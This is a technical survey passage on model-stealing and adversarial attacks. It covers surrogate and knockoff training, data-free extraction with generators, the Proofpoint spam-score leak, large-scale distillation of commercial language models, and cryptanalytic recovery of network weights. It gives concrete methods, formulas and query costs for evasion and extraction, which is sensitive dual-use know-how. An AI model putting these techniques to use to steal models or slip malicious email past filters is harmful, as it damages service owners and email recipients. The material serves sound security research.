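These success rates are a poor guide to how the attack would work on a modern image classifier. An ε of 0.3 is about 77 levels on the scale of 0 to 255, nearly ten times the budget of 8 common for photographs. The rates also include digits that the targets got wrong without any attack, about 5% for MetaMind and 8% for Amazon and Google. The services, all from 2016 or earlier, also produced rather weak models, whereas several small networks trained by Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* classified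 about 99% of MNIST digits correctly.

MNIST is also unusual. Tramèr and colleagues found that more than 80% of its pixels are pure black or white, and only 6% have values between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding every pixel to black or white therefore removes almost all of an adversarial change of up to 0.3 per pixel. With rounding, an ordinary network misclassified at most 11.4% of digits under an iterative white-box attack. Photographs have no such simple fix, so attacks and defences that work on MNIST may not work on them.

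### Why an inaccurate surrogate can be enough

The surrogate trained from MNIST seeds classified 81.20% of the remaining test digits correctly, and the one trained from trackpad digits only 67.00%, but their attack success rates differed by less than six points. The main reason is that the fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of the gradient for each pixel, and a surrogate can mislabel many digits and still get enough of those signs right for the attack to work.

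In a linear model whose weights all have the same size, an attacker who has the right sign for a share p of the inputs gets 2p − 1 times the full white-box effect. If 60% of the signs are right, the attacker gets 20% of the full effect. Random signs for a digit's 784 pixels typically give 1/√784 of it, or less than 4%. Even fairly weak agreement therefore has more than five times the effect of random guessing, and with a budget as large as 0.3, a fifth of the full effect may be enough to change the label.

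Papernot and colleagues tested whether the signs on their surrogates were related to those on a target they had trained themselves. A chi-square test strongly rejected independence for every surrogate. For the surrogate they examined round by round, the signs agreed most often near the centre of the picture, where the digit is, and the agreement increased as training continued. But the surrogate with the highest transfer rate had the lowest test statistic, so the test doesn't measure how useful the agreement is. (A later section covers why adversarial examples transfer.)

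A surrogate's accuracy still matters. In another experiment, Papernot and colleagues trained nine surrogates with different architectures from the same 150 seeds and attacked a digit classifier with ε = 0.4. The surrogates' accuracy ranged from 69% to 83% and their success rates from 43% to 76%, and the two had a correlation of about 0.88. The three surrogates without convolutional layers had the lowest accuracies and the lowest success rates. The drop from 76% to 43% is large, although Papernot and colleagues conclude that the choice of architecture has a limited impact. The best surrogate also had the target's architecture, which a real attacker would not know.

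In a test on German traffic signs, however, adversarial examples from a surrogate with 60% accuracy transferred about as well as, or better than, those from two surrogates with 71%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs is therefore only a rough guide to how well a surrogate will work. An attacker who can make a few more queries would do better to test some adversarial examples on the target.

### Testing defences through a surrogate

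A surrogate trained on the target's labels copies its answers but need not copy its gradients, which makes the surrogate useful against gradient masking. Papernot and colleagues tested this on defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner later broke with a stronger white-box attack. Distillation makes the model's gradients very small near the training pictures, so the fast gradient sign method mostly failed when used directly on the defended model. The same method succeeded through an ordinary surrogate trained on that model's labels, however strongly the researchers had applied the distillation.

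Adversarial training gave a more mixed result. Papernot and colleagues trained digit classifiers on one-step adversarial examples with two perturbation sizes, then attacked them with perturbations at least as large as those used in training.

| ε in training | ε in the attack | Success of examples made on the target | Success of examples made on the surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
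| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

After training with ε = 0.15, the black-box surrogate attack did much better than the white-box attack, which is a clear sign of gradient masking. After training with ε = 0.3, the surrogate attack almost completely failed at the same ε. Papernot and colleagues conclude that robustness to very small changes is a form of gradient masking, while robustness to larger changes can stop the surrogate attack.

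The 1.31% comes from one target and one kind of surrogate, and later results were less favourable to the defence. Tramèr and colleagues trained five small MNIST networks on one-step adversarial examples with ε = 0.3, then attacked them with one-step examples made on other networks. The most successful source fooled the target on 9% to 32% of digits, depending on the architecture. For four of the five networks, these transferred examples fooled the target more often than examples made directly on it. One of the four misclassified 3.7% of the direct examples but 29.3% of the transferred ones.

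Tramèr and colleagues explain that this kind of training can lower the loss either by making the model robust or by making its loss curve so sharply near each picture that a single gradient points in a poor direction. Adversarial examples made on another model avoid that problem. Their attacker had an easier task than Papernot's, because the other networks were trained on the same data as the target. Even so, a low success rate with one surrogate does not show that a model resists transfer in general.

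Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, make the same argument about defences that hide gradients. They tested four such defences against which Papernot's attack and another transfer attack worked poorly, and warn that testing with such attacks gives a false sense of security. Their method adds random noise of different strengths to the pictures the attacker wants to alter, then trains a surrogate to match the target's logits on these noisy copies. The noise shows how the target's scores change around each picture, and the surrogate has smooth gradients even if the defended model does not. The resulting adversarial examples fooled models that the other two attacks could not.

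These surrogates learn from real pictures with noise added, so this is consistent with the failure of pure noise as training input. But the method requires logits, so the attacker needs more access than one who sees only labels. A service that returns every confidence value to enough decimal places reveals nearly the same information, as the ZOO attack showed.

### Surrogates of a different type from the target

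An attacker who sees only labels may not know whether the target is a neural network. In the companion study, Papernot and colleagues therefore measured how well adversarial examples transfer within and between types of model, again on MNIST. For each type, they first trained five models, each on a separate set of 10,000 digits. Adversarial examples transferred between logistic-regression models more than 94% of the time and between neural networks at least 49% of the time. They transferred less reliably from one SVM, decision tree or nearest-neighbour classifier to another of the same type.

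The researchers then trained one model of each type on all 50,000 training digits. The SVM misclassified 91.43% of the adversarial examples made on logistic regression, and the decision tree misclassified 87.42%. A majority vote of all five models still misclassified 44.14%, so combining different types did not stop the attack. The neural network was the most resistant target, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on which model was used to make the examples. The decision tree was the least resistant, with error rates between 47.20% and 89.29%.

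The results for trees as a source are hard to compare with those for other models. To fool a tree, the attacker finds a nearby branch that ends in a different label and changes only the pixels that the branch tests. These changes were about a tenth of the average size of those used to fool the neural network, logistic regression or the SVM. Low transfer from trees could be due to the smaller changes rather than to trees themselves.

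A good surrogate must also be able to learn from the target's labels. SVMs produced adversarial examples that transferred well, but an SVM surrogate matched only about 12% of a neural network's labels, compared with 10% for guessing among ten digits. Logistic regression was more versatile and reached its best fidelity after about 1,600 queries. With the alternating step, it matched 69% of a neural network's labels, compared with 89% for a neural-network surrogate. An attacker can thus succeed without knowing the target's type, but guessing wrong weakens the attack, especially if the target is a neural network.

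### Harder images

Researchers still use the basic method. In *Surrogate-guided adversarial attacks*, Asimopoulos, Radoglou-Grammatikis and colleagues (2025) trained surrogates on a target's labels to run white-box attacks on the surrogates. They report that this worked as well as standard black-box attacks such as ZOO. Later query attacks need far fewer queries than ZOO, so the result doesn't show that a surrogate is the better choice today.

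Pictures more complex than digits require more seeds, and each extra seed adds queries. For the traffic signs, Papernot and colleagues started with 500 or 1,000 pictures, which grew to 32,000 or 64,000 after six rounds of doubling. *HODA* (2021) describes a later variant that makes three new inputs from each picture instead of one, each moved a step towards a randomly chosen label. The extra inputs are meant to improve the surrogate, but they also require more queries.

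More rounds do not make up for a lack of varied seeds. *MAZE* (2020), which proposes a rival method, tested Jacobian-based augmentation on several datasets harder than MNIST and found that accuracy stopped improving after six rounds. The surrogate reached 62.65% accuracy on FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), compared with 91.04% for the target, and only 25.11% on CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 92.26%. Surrogates trained on pure noise reached 37.59% on FashionMNIST and 10.00% on CIFAR-10, the latter no better than guessing. These figures measure accuracy, not attack success, so they don't rule out some transfer. A step of fixed size from a photograph of a cat gives only a slightly altered photograph of the same cat, but a surrogate needs to learn how the target classifies cats of other colours, in other positions and against other backgrounds.

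## Finding inputs to train the surrogate on

Jacobian-based augmentation works poorly on photographs because it only makes small changes to its seed images. Training a better surrogate requires more varied pictures for the target to label, and these are easiest to collect from the internet.

### Unrelated public pictures

*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) assumes an attacker who doesn't know the target's training data, its architecture or even what its classes mean. The attacker takes pictures from a large public collection, such as the 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet, sends them to the target and records the confidence values it returns. The attacker then trains a surrogate, the "knockoff", to give the same values for the same pictures.

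Orekondy and colleagues copied four classifiers, which sorted everyday objects, bird species, indoor scenes and stages of diabetic eye disease. Every knockoff reached at least 82% of its target's accuracy, even though the bird knockoff's training pictures lacked more than 90% of the species it was tested on. The object classifier had a class for Homer Simpson, and its knockoff recognised 92% of the test pictures of him without having seen one in training. It had learned from other pictures for which the target assigned some probability to Homer, presumably because they shared his colours or outlines. A knockoff of the object classifier trained only on top labels, which contain less of this information, still reached 76% of the target's accuracy. The researchers also made a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis API for about $30.

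An attacker with a small query budget can try to choose the most useful pictures. This is a form of active learning, in which a learner picks examples for an expert to label, but here the target labels them. The attacker starts with pictures from many categories and uses reinforcement learning to decide which categories to draw from next. The rewards are higher for pictures that the target labels confidently, for a varied mix of labels, and for pictures on which the knockoff's output still differs from the target's. In one test, this method needed 10,000 queries to reach 68.3% accuracy while random choice needed 60,000, although random choice generally did surprisingly well.

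### How closely the pictures must resemble the training data

Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) tested how much the choice of pictures matters in *Data-Free Model Extraction*. They copied a CIFAR-10 classifier first using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes from the same larger collection, and then using less similar data. *MAZE* includes a similar test of Knockoff Nets on four targets.

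| Test | Target's task | Target's accuracy | Pictures sent as queries | Surrogate's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truong and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | CIFAR-100 | 93.5% |
| | CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | SVHN (photographed house numbers) | At most 66.6% |
| | CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | MNIST (handwritten digits) | At most 37.2% |
| | SVHN | 96.2% | Random noise | Over 84% |
| *MAZE* | CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | CIFAR-100 | 82.6% |
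| | SVHN | 95.3% | CIFAR-10 | 92.8% |
| | Traffic signs | 97.4% | CIFAR-10 | 89.9% |
| | FashionMNIST | 91.0% | MNIST | 47.3% |

The attacker's pictures should resemble the target's training data because the surrogate learns to match the target only on the kinds of picture the attacker sends. Two networks can label every house number identically and still label cats and dogs differently, since house numbers contain no fur, ears or muzzles. Truong and colleagues also mixed CIFAR-10 pictures with house numbers or digits, and the surrogate's accuracy fell as the share of CIFAR-10 pictures decreased.

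Variety seems to matter too. Photographs of animals and vehicles were good enough to copy a house-number classifier, but house numbers were not good enough to copy an animal and vehicle classifier. Photographs probably contain most of the edges and curves that distinguish digits, along with many other features. Truong and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the difficulty of the task. Random noise also worked for copying the house-number classifier, which supports their explanation.

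The Knockoff Nets results look better than these, especially for birds and eye scans. One likely reason is that the knockoffs started from public pretrained models, which could already pick out useful features in photographs, while the surrogates in *MAZE* started from random parameters. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) retested the Knockoff Nets attack and, according to the survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), found that it worked well even when the surrogate's architecture differed from the target's, provided that both started from pretrained models.

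Truong and colleagues suspect that collecting well-matched pictures for a difficult task could cost nearly as much as training a model from scratch. That is plausible for medical scans but less so for everyday photographs, because an attacker can download those without labels.

### Generating the inputs

An attacker with no suitable pictures can train a second network, called a generator, to make them. *MAZE* and *Data-Free Model Extraction* independently developed this attack in 2020. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into a picture. If T is the target, S the surrogate and L a measure of how much their outputs differ, the attacker tries to solve

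min over S, max over G: the average over z of L(T(G(z)), S(G(z)))

In other words, the attacker trains the generator to make pictures on which the two models disagree, and trains the surrogate to agree with the target on those pictures. As the surrogate improves, the generator has to find new disagreements. The pictures don't have to look like anything in particular. The attack repeats two steps until the query budget runs out:

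1. Generate a batch of pictures, estimate how changing them would affect the disagreement, and adjust the generator to increase it.
2. Generate several new batches, query the target with them, and train the surrogate to match its answers.

The first step is difficult because the disagreement depends on the target, whose gradient the attacker can't compute. The attacker therefore estimates it with a form of finite differences. For a picture x made up of d numbers, the estimate is

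∇L(x) ≈ (1/m) · Σᵢ d · [L(x + huᵢ) − L(x)] / h · uᵢ

where u₁ to uₘ are random directions of length 1 and h is a small step, 0.001 in both studies. The generator has millions of parameters, and estimating a slope for each would take far too many queries. Both attacks instead estimate the gradient only for the picture, which has 3,072 numbers in CIFAR-10. Backpropagation through the generator then gives the exact effect of each parameter on the picture, and combining the two gives the update.

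### What the gradient estimate costs

Each picture used to train the generator takes m + 1 queries, one for the picture itself and one for each direction. Each picture used to train the surrogate takes one. *MAZE* uses batches of 128 pictures and ten directions, and trains the surrogate on five batches for each generator update, so one round takes

128 × (11 + 5) = 2,048 queries

Only 640 of these train the surrogate. The default budget of 30 million queries allows about 14,600 rounds. After each round, the attacker retrains the surrogate on earlier pictures, using the answers already collected, so its accuracy on them doesn't drop. This takes no extra queries and raised accuracy by 7.3% on average.

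Truong and colleagues found that a single random direction was enough. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.014 with the true gradient, but the measured slope still shows which way along it the disagreement increases. When they reversed half the updates at random, the surrogate's accuracy never exceeded 20%. The attack reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after about 10 million queries with one direction and 20 million with ten, because using one direction left more of the queries for training the surrogate. In *MAZE*'s tests, by contrast, using only one direction reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10.

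The studies also measure disagreement differently. *MAZE* uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. When the two models nearly agree, this divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference, so its gradient shrinks as the surrogate improves. Truong and colleagues sum the absolute differences between the logits, which gives a steadier gradient. With 20 million queries, their surrogate reached 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 76.7% when they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

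To use logits, the attacker has to recover them from the confidence values. Suppose the logits for three classes are 4, 1 and −5. Softmax turns them into confidences of about 95.2%, 4.7% and 0.01%, whose logarithms are −0.05, −3.05 and −9.05. Subtracting the average of the logarithms, −4.05, gives back 4, 1 and −5. This works because the original logits average zero, as they very nearly did in the three networks that Truong and colleagues checked. When they skipped the subtraction, the surrogate's accuracy fell from 88.1% to 73.2%. Like ZOO, the method needs confidence values with enough decimal places.

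| Target | Target's accuracy | Attack | Queries | Surrogate's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 95.25% | *MAZE* | 30 million | 94.32% |
| SVHN | 96.2% | *Data-Free Model Extraction* | 2 million | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.26% | *MAZE* | 30 million | 89.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | *Data-Free Model Extraction* | 20 million | 88.1% |

The CIFAR-10 figure for *MAZE* is in doubt. Truong and colleagues tried to reproduce the attack from the paper with a budget of 20 million queries and reached only 45.6%. They say the *MAZE* team declined to share its code. The smaller budget is unlikely to explain such a large gap, but a difference in settings could, because these attacks are sensitive to tuning. Truong and colleagues admit that their query counts leave out the queries they used for tuning.

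Even without tuning, generated data are expensive. At the Clarifai price used earlier, 20 million queries would cost about $48,000, and 30 million about $72,000. Querying with the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-100 would cost $114. In the tests in *MAZE*, doing so produced a CIFAR-10 surrogate with 82.56% accuracy, only about seven points below the result with generated data. An attacker with any reasonable photographs would therefore do better to start with those. Truong and colleagues suggest training a first surrogate on public pictures and then improving it with a generator. A version of *MAZE* that uses 100 pictures from the target's training data reduced the number of queries by a factor of between 2 and 24.

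Later methods train two surrogates so that they don't have to estimate the target's gradient. In *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023), James Beetham and colleagues train the generator to make pictures on which the two surrogates disagree. At least one surrogate must be wrong about the target on such a picture, so the target's output is informative. The attacker holds both surrogates and can compute the generator's gradient exactly, so every query goes towards training the surrogates. The generator's update doesn't use the target's scores either, so the method suits targets that return only labels. However, the two surrogates can make the same mistake, and the generator isn't trained to find pictures where they do.

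### Surrogates that need no queries

Some attackers cannot query the target before the real attempt, or want to avoid being noticed. They can train a surrogate on a public dataset for the same task, using its existing labels instead of the target's outputs. A surrogate trained this way learns the task but not the target's particular mistakes. Šrndić and Laskov used this method in their attack on PDFrate.

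An attacker who downloads a public pretrained model also avoids training one. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, lists both options in *Create Proxy AI Model* and says such models simulate complete access to the target offline. But the gradients come from a different model, so the attack still depends on transfer. If the downloaded model has the wrong classes, the attacker can replace its last layer and train the new one on a modest number of labelled pictures.

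The best public model to use is the one the target was made from. Many companies fine-tune an open model, which means continuing its training on their own data, and some name the model in their documentation. Developers with little data often freeze the early layers and train only the last few. The target then contains exact copies of layers that anyone can download, so the attacker has white-box access to part of the target.

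Bolun Wang and colleagues described an attack on such models in 2018. The attacker changes a photograph until the frozen layers give nearly the same output for it as for a different picture. The target's private layers then receive nearly the same numbers for both pictures and tend to classify them the same way, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about those layers. If the company has retrained every layer, the open model only approximates the target, and the approximation is usually worse the longer the retraining went on.

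### Scores exposed by accident

Some systems reveal a model's scores in places their designers didn't think of as an interface. The best-known case is Proof Pudding, an attack on the security company Proofpoint's spam filter. Pearce and Landers (2019) published the code as *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, to accompany a talk at the DerbyCon security conference. MITRE's public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the attack as *CVE-2019-20634*.

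The filter wrote its scores into each email's header, the block of technical information that mail programs usually hide. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that outsiders could see these scores by writing to an address that didn't exist. The filter could score such a message and pass it on to the customer's mail server. The server then returned it to the sender with the scores attached, so each returned email was in effect a query with score feedback.

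According to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which republishes MITRE's account of the case, the researchers chose one of the scores, "mlxlogscore", which usually ran from 1 to 999, with higher values for safer emails. They then trained a small neural network to predict it from the words in an email, ignoring their order. This copy showed that words such as "calculation" and "asset" improved the score, while words such as "software" and "unsub" made it worse. The researchers used this to write malicious emails that got better scores from the real filter.

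Proofpoint accepted that all versions of its Email Protection product were affected but rated the severity low, at 3.7 out of 10. It pointed out that the copied engine detects only spam, not viruses or other malware, and that the product doesn't use "mlxlogscore" directly to block messages. It also said it updates its spam rules every five minutes and that most customers use a second, newer engine, which adapts to each recipient. Customers could prevent the leak by rejecting mail to invalid addresses before it reached their servers.

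These points are about how much damage an attacker could do, not whether the copy worked. But they weaken PromptRiskDB's statement that the researchers bypassed the email protection system. A better intermediate score does not guarantee delivery, and the vulnerability entry says only that attackers could get preferable scores "with a goal of delivering malicious emails".

Other products have the same problem. In *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), Pearce and Severi advise security testers to look for scores in email headers and for numbers in "seemingly arbitrary places". They recommend using model extraction "all the time" because a local copy of the model gives the tester control over every input.

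### Copying language models

For a language model, the training data are pairs of prompts and responses. The attacker sends prompts to the target, records its responses and trains another model to produce the same text. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and choose each one based on everything before it. For a prompt x and a response made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the usual loss is

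L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the surrogate gives to the token the target chose. This is the same cross-entropy loss that developers use for image classifiers, applied to one token at a time. The attacker sees only the target's chosen tokens, so the feedback resembles top labels without scores, but a response of 500 tokens provides 500 labels for a single query.

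Such a copy can serve as a surrogate for adversarial attacks. In 2020, Eric Wallace, Mitchell Stern and Dawn Song trained copies of translation systems and used them to create adversarial inputs. According to PromptRiskDB, these inputs made Google Translate and Systran mistranslate chosen words and drop whole sentences.

The largest reported campaigns had a different purpose, to copy capabilities. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, in breach of its terms of service.

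| Company | Exchanges | Main capabilities sought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading other models' answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use as an agent, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent, tool use |

The choice of prompts matters, as the choice of pictures does. The three campaigns together involved fewer queries than the 20 million that Truong and colleagues used to copy a classifier that sorts tiny photographs into ten classes. But the prompts targeted specific skills, and each response contained far more information than ten confidence values. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which gives the new model a method to imitate as well as a result. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax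 redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. It has a commercial interest in the matter and used the findings to argue for controls on exports of AI chips to China. Its announcement includes no reply from the accused companies. OpenAI has made a similar accusation, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek's employees had systematically harvested outputs from OpenAI's models, according to Just Security.

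In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), which names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies in Anthropic's report. The US agencies say that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy.

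The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek had released both by January 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but the advisory's list doesn't distinguish between versions.

In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). Anthropic also calls it a widely used and legitimate method, and says AI companies routinely distil their own models. The dispute is therefore about permission, and about how much of Chinese developers' progress came from distillation. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor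 among several. Counting exchanges can't settle this, because it doesn't measure how much worse the Chinese models would have been without them.

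## Recovering the target's actual parameters

An attacker who recovers the target's parameters needs no surrogate, and the adversarial examples don't have to transfer. The attacker treats the target's answers as equations and solves for the parameters. If the recovered model is functionally equivalent to the target, the two can differ only through rounding errors, which matter only for inputs extremely close to a decision boundary.

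### Solving equations for a linear model

In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek described an early attack of this kind on linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and chooses the label by the sign of the total. An attacker who sees only labels can first search for an input on the decision boundary, where the total is zero. The attacker then changes one feature, which moves the total away from zero, and searches for the change in a second feature that brings it back. If raising feature 1 by 2 units requires lowering feature 2 by 0.5, then 2w₁ = 0.5w₂, so w₂ is four times w₁.

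Repeating this for every feature gives all the weights relative to the first. The attacker never learns their absolute size, but multiplying all the weights and the bias by the same positive number doesn't change any label. With 784 features and 20 queries per search, the attack takes about 16,000 queries.

Confidence values make it much cheaper. In 2016, Florian Tramèr and four co-authors showed this in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. A logistic-regression model with two classes returns the confidence

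p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)), which means that ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The attacker can calculate the left-hand side, the log-odds, from the model's confidence. The right-hand side is a linear equation in the unknown weights w and bias b. An input of all zeros gives b. An input with a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere gives w₁ + b, and subtracting b leaves w₁. If the zero input returns a confidence of 0.7311 and the second returns 0.6225, the log-odds are 1.0 and 0.5, so b is 1 and w₁ is −0.5.

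A 28-by-28 digit has 784 features, so the attacker needs 785 queries, well within the 2,500 that Clarifai offered free. Any 785 linearly independent inputs work, including ordinary pictures. With more than two classes, the logarithm of the ratio of two classes' confidences gives the difference between their weights, and the number of queries stays the same. The surrogates that Papernot and colleagues trained on such a classifier's labels took thousands of queries and only approximated it.

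Like ZOO, the attack needs precise confidence values. Log-odds of 8 correspond to a confidence of 0.9997, but a service that rounds to two decimal places would return 1.00. The attacker can't calculate the log-odds from 1.00, and would have to choose inputs that receive lower confidence values.

### What a change of slope reveals

Many neural networks are piecewise linear. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted total of its inputs and applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which passes on positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as no neuron switches between zero and positive output, the network's output changes at a constant rate. When one does switch, that rate changes abruptly. Papers call the inputs where this happens critical points, and they are the boundaries between the linear pieces.

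To find a joint, the attacker moves along a straight line through the space of inputs and measures the output and slope at both ends of a segment. Suppose the output starts at 1 with a slope of 1 and ends at 4 with a slope of 5, over a segment of length 1. Lines drawn through these endpoints with these slopes meet halfway along the segment, at an output of 1.5. If the target returns 1.5 there, the attacker has found a joint. Any other value means the segment contains several joints, so the attacker splits it and tries again.

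Only one neuron switches at a joint, so subtracting the gradient on one side from the gradient on the other cancels the contributions of all the other neurons. Suppose a neuron has weights of 3, −6 and 1.5 for three inputs, and the next layer multiplies its output by 2. The gradient then changes by 6, −12 and 3. The attacker doesn't know the factor of 2, but can see that the weights have the ratio 1 : −2 : 0.5. The attacker doesn't need the exact scale, because doubling a neuron's weights and bias and halving the weight on its output leaves the network's function unchanged.

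The sign is a bigger problem. A neuron with weights of −3, 6 and −1.5 and the opposite bias has the same joint and causes the same change of slope, but it is on where the first neuron is off. The two neurons' contributions differ only by a linear function, which the rest of the network could supply, so an attacker can't tell them apart from a single joint. A layer of 256 neurons therefore has 2²⁵⁶ possible combinations of signs.

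The attacker works through the network one layer at a time. A first-layer neuron has the same weight ratios at each of its joints, while the ratios for a deeper neuron depend on which earlier neurons are on, so the ratios that keep recurring belong to the first layer. After finding the signs of the first-layer neurons, the attacker can calculate that layer's outputs for any input and treat them as the second layer's inputs. Neurons that are off output zero, so each joint in the second layer reveals only some of a neuron's weights, and the attacker has to combine results from several joints to recover the rest.

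### Finding the signs

Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov published an attack of this kind in 2020. The number of queries was polynomial, growing as a power of the network's size rather than exponentially. But in most deeper layers they had to try every combination of signs, so their examples had at most a few tens of neurons beyond the first layer.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab et al., 2023) replaced this search with a polynomial-time method. In the first layer, the attacker can usually find a small change to the input that moves one neuron's total and no other. If the output changes, that neuron is on. This rarely works in deeper layers, because neurons that are off block part of any change. In a network with 3,072 inputs and eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, the attacker could move the second layer's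 inputs in about 127 independent directions, the third layer's in 80, and those of the last few layers in only 68.

The attacker looks for the input change that moves the chosen neuron most, and applies it in both directions from one of the neuron's joints, where its ReLU switches between off and on. The output usually changes more on the side where the neuron is on, because the ReLU blocks the neuron's change on the other side. Changes in other neurons can hide this difference, so the attacker repeats the test at 200 joints and takes a majority vote on which side is on.

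In layers 3 to 7 of the same network, the vote gave the right sign for 1,277 of 1,280 neurons. The three errors were among the least decisive votes, so the attacker would know to recheck them. The vote takes three queries per joint, or 153,600 per layer, not counting the queries needed to find the joints. Faster algebraic methods found every sign in the other three layers. The whole job would take about 30 minutes on a 256-core computer.

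Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed the exponential obstacle, but their experiment on a network with 1,249,802 parameters recovered only its 2,048 signs. They assumed that the attacker already knew the weight ratios from the 2020 method. In 2024, Foerster and colleagues recovered both the ratios and the signs, on networks with at most 100 hidden neurons. Recovering the ratios, which the larger experiment had skipped, took most of the running time.

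### Following the boundary's bends

An attacker who sees only labels can't measure the output's slope. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, use the shape of the decision boundary instead. The boundary is flat within each linear piece of the network and bends where a neuron switches. The attack finds a neuron's weight ratios as follows:

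1. Find two inputs with different labels, and locate the boundary between them by binary search.
2. Find a second boundary point nearby and continue in the same direction until the boundary turns away from the straight line. The bend is a joint.
3. Measure the boundary's direction on both sides of the bend. The boundary is locally flat, so the procedure for a linear classifier works here too.
4. Find another bend caused by the same neuron and combine the two.

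The attacker needs two bends because one doesn't fully determine the neuron's direction. In three dimensions, the two flat pieces of boundary at a bend meet in a line, which lies in the plane where the neuron switches. Many planes contain that line, but the second bend gives a different line in the same plane, and only one plane contains both.

To find a neuron's sign, the attacker moves along the boundary in both directions from a bend until a neuron in a later layer switches. On the side where the chosen neuron is active, it contributes to the changes in later layers, so their values change about 1.2 times as fast on average. The next bend therefore tends to be closer on that side. A majority vote over 100 to 1,000 bends determined the sign.

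Carlini and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 network with 935,370 parameters and 832 hidden neurons. They recovered all the signs and usually recovered the weights to at least 18 bits of precision. Recovering the weights took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine with graphics processors, and recovering the signs would take about 8.5 hours more.

But this was only a proof of concept. The program calculated gradients from the model instead of estimating them through queries, and it assumed that the attacker had recovered all earlier layers perfectly. The running time also excludes working out which bends belong to the same neuron, which would have taken weeks without further optimisation.

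The early layers needed a few thousand bends each, and the later ones up to millions. A real attacker would have to measure the boundary's direction twice per bend, and each measurement would take 3,071 binary searches. At 40 queries per search, one bend would take about 250,000 queries. A million bends would take about 250 billion, which would cost about $600 million at Clarifai's price. An attack that needs only a polynomial number of queries can therefore still be unaffordable, although a cleverer implementation might need far fewer.

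### Neurons that almost never switch

An attacker can find a neuron from bends in the decision boundary only if the neuron switches between on and off. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) argue that some neurons in deep networks switch too rarely to be found this way. They trained 20-layer networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST and looked in each layer for the neurons that were most nearly always on or always off. These neurons' chance of being in the other state fell exponentially with depth. In a search that found a million bends, each neuron's share of the bends was proportional to its chance of switching. An attacker might therefore need exponentially many queries to find a deep neuron that is almost always on.

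A neuron that is always off has no effect on the output, so the attacker can ignore it. A neuron that is always on feeds the next layer, so leaving it out makes the weights recovered for that layer slightly wrong. Ito and colleagues found that collecting more bends reduced this error only up to a point. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had expected the next layer to absorb such neurons because they behave linearly. They had found none in their trained network.

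The disagreement is mainly about depth. The 2024 label-only experiment used four hidden layers, so the 20-layer results don't contradict it, but they undermine the claim that the attack stays polynomial as networks get deeper. Ito and colleagues also propose recovering the missing weights from joints in the following layer. The copy then matches the target as long as the neuron stays on. It almost certainly does for random inputs, but an adversarial input might turn it off.

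The same team's follow-up from September 2026, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026), finds the signs from bends that the attacker has already collected, usually without new queries. On the side where a neuron is on, its weights contribute to the direction of the boundary, so the angle between the weights and that direction varies more from bend to bend. With 50 bends per neuron, this method gave the right sign for 506 of 510 neurons in layers 2 to 5 of an MNIST network, excluding neurons that never switched.

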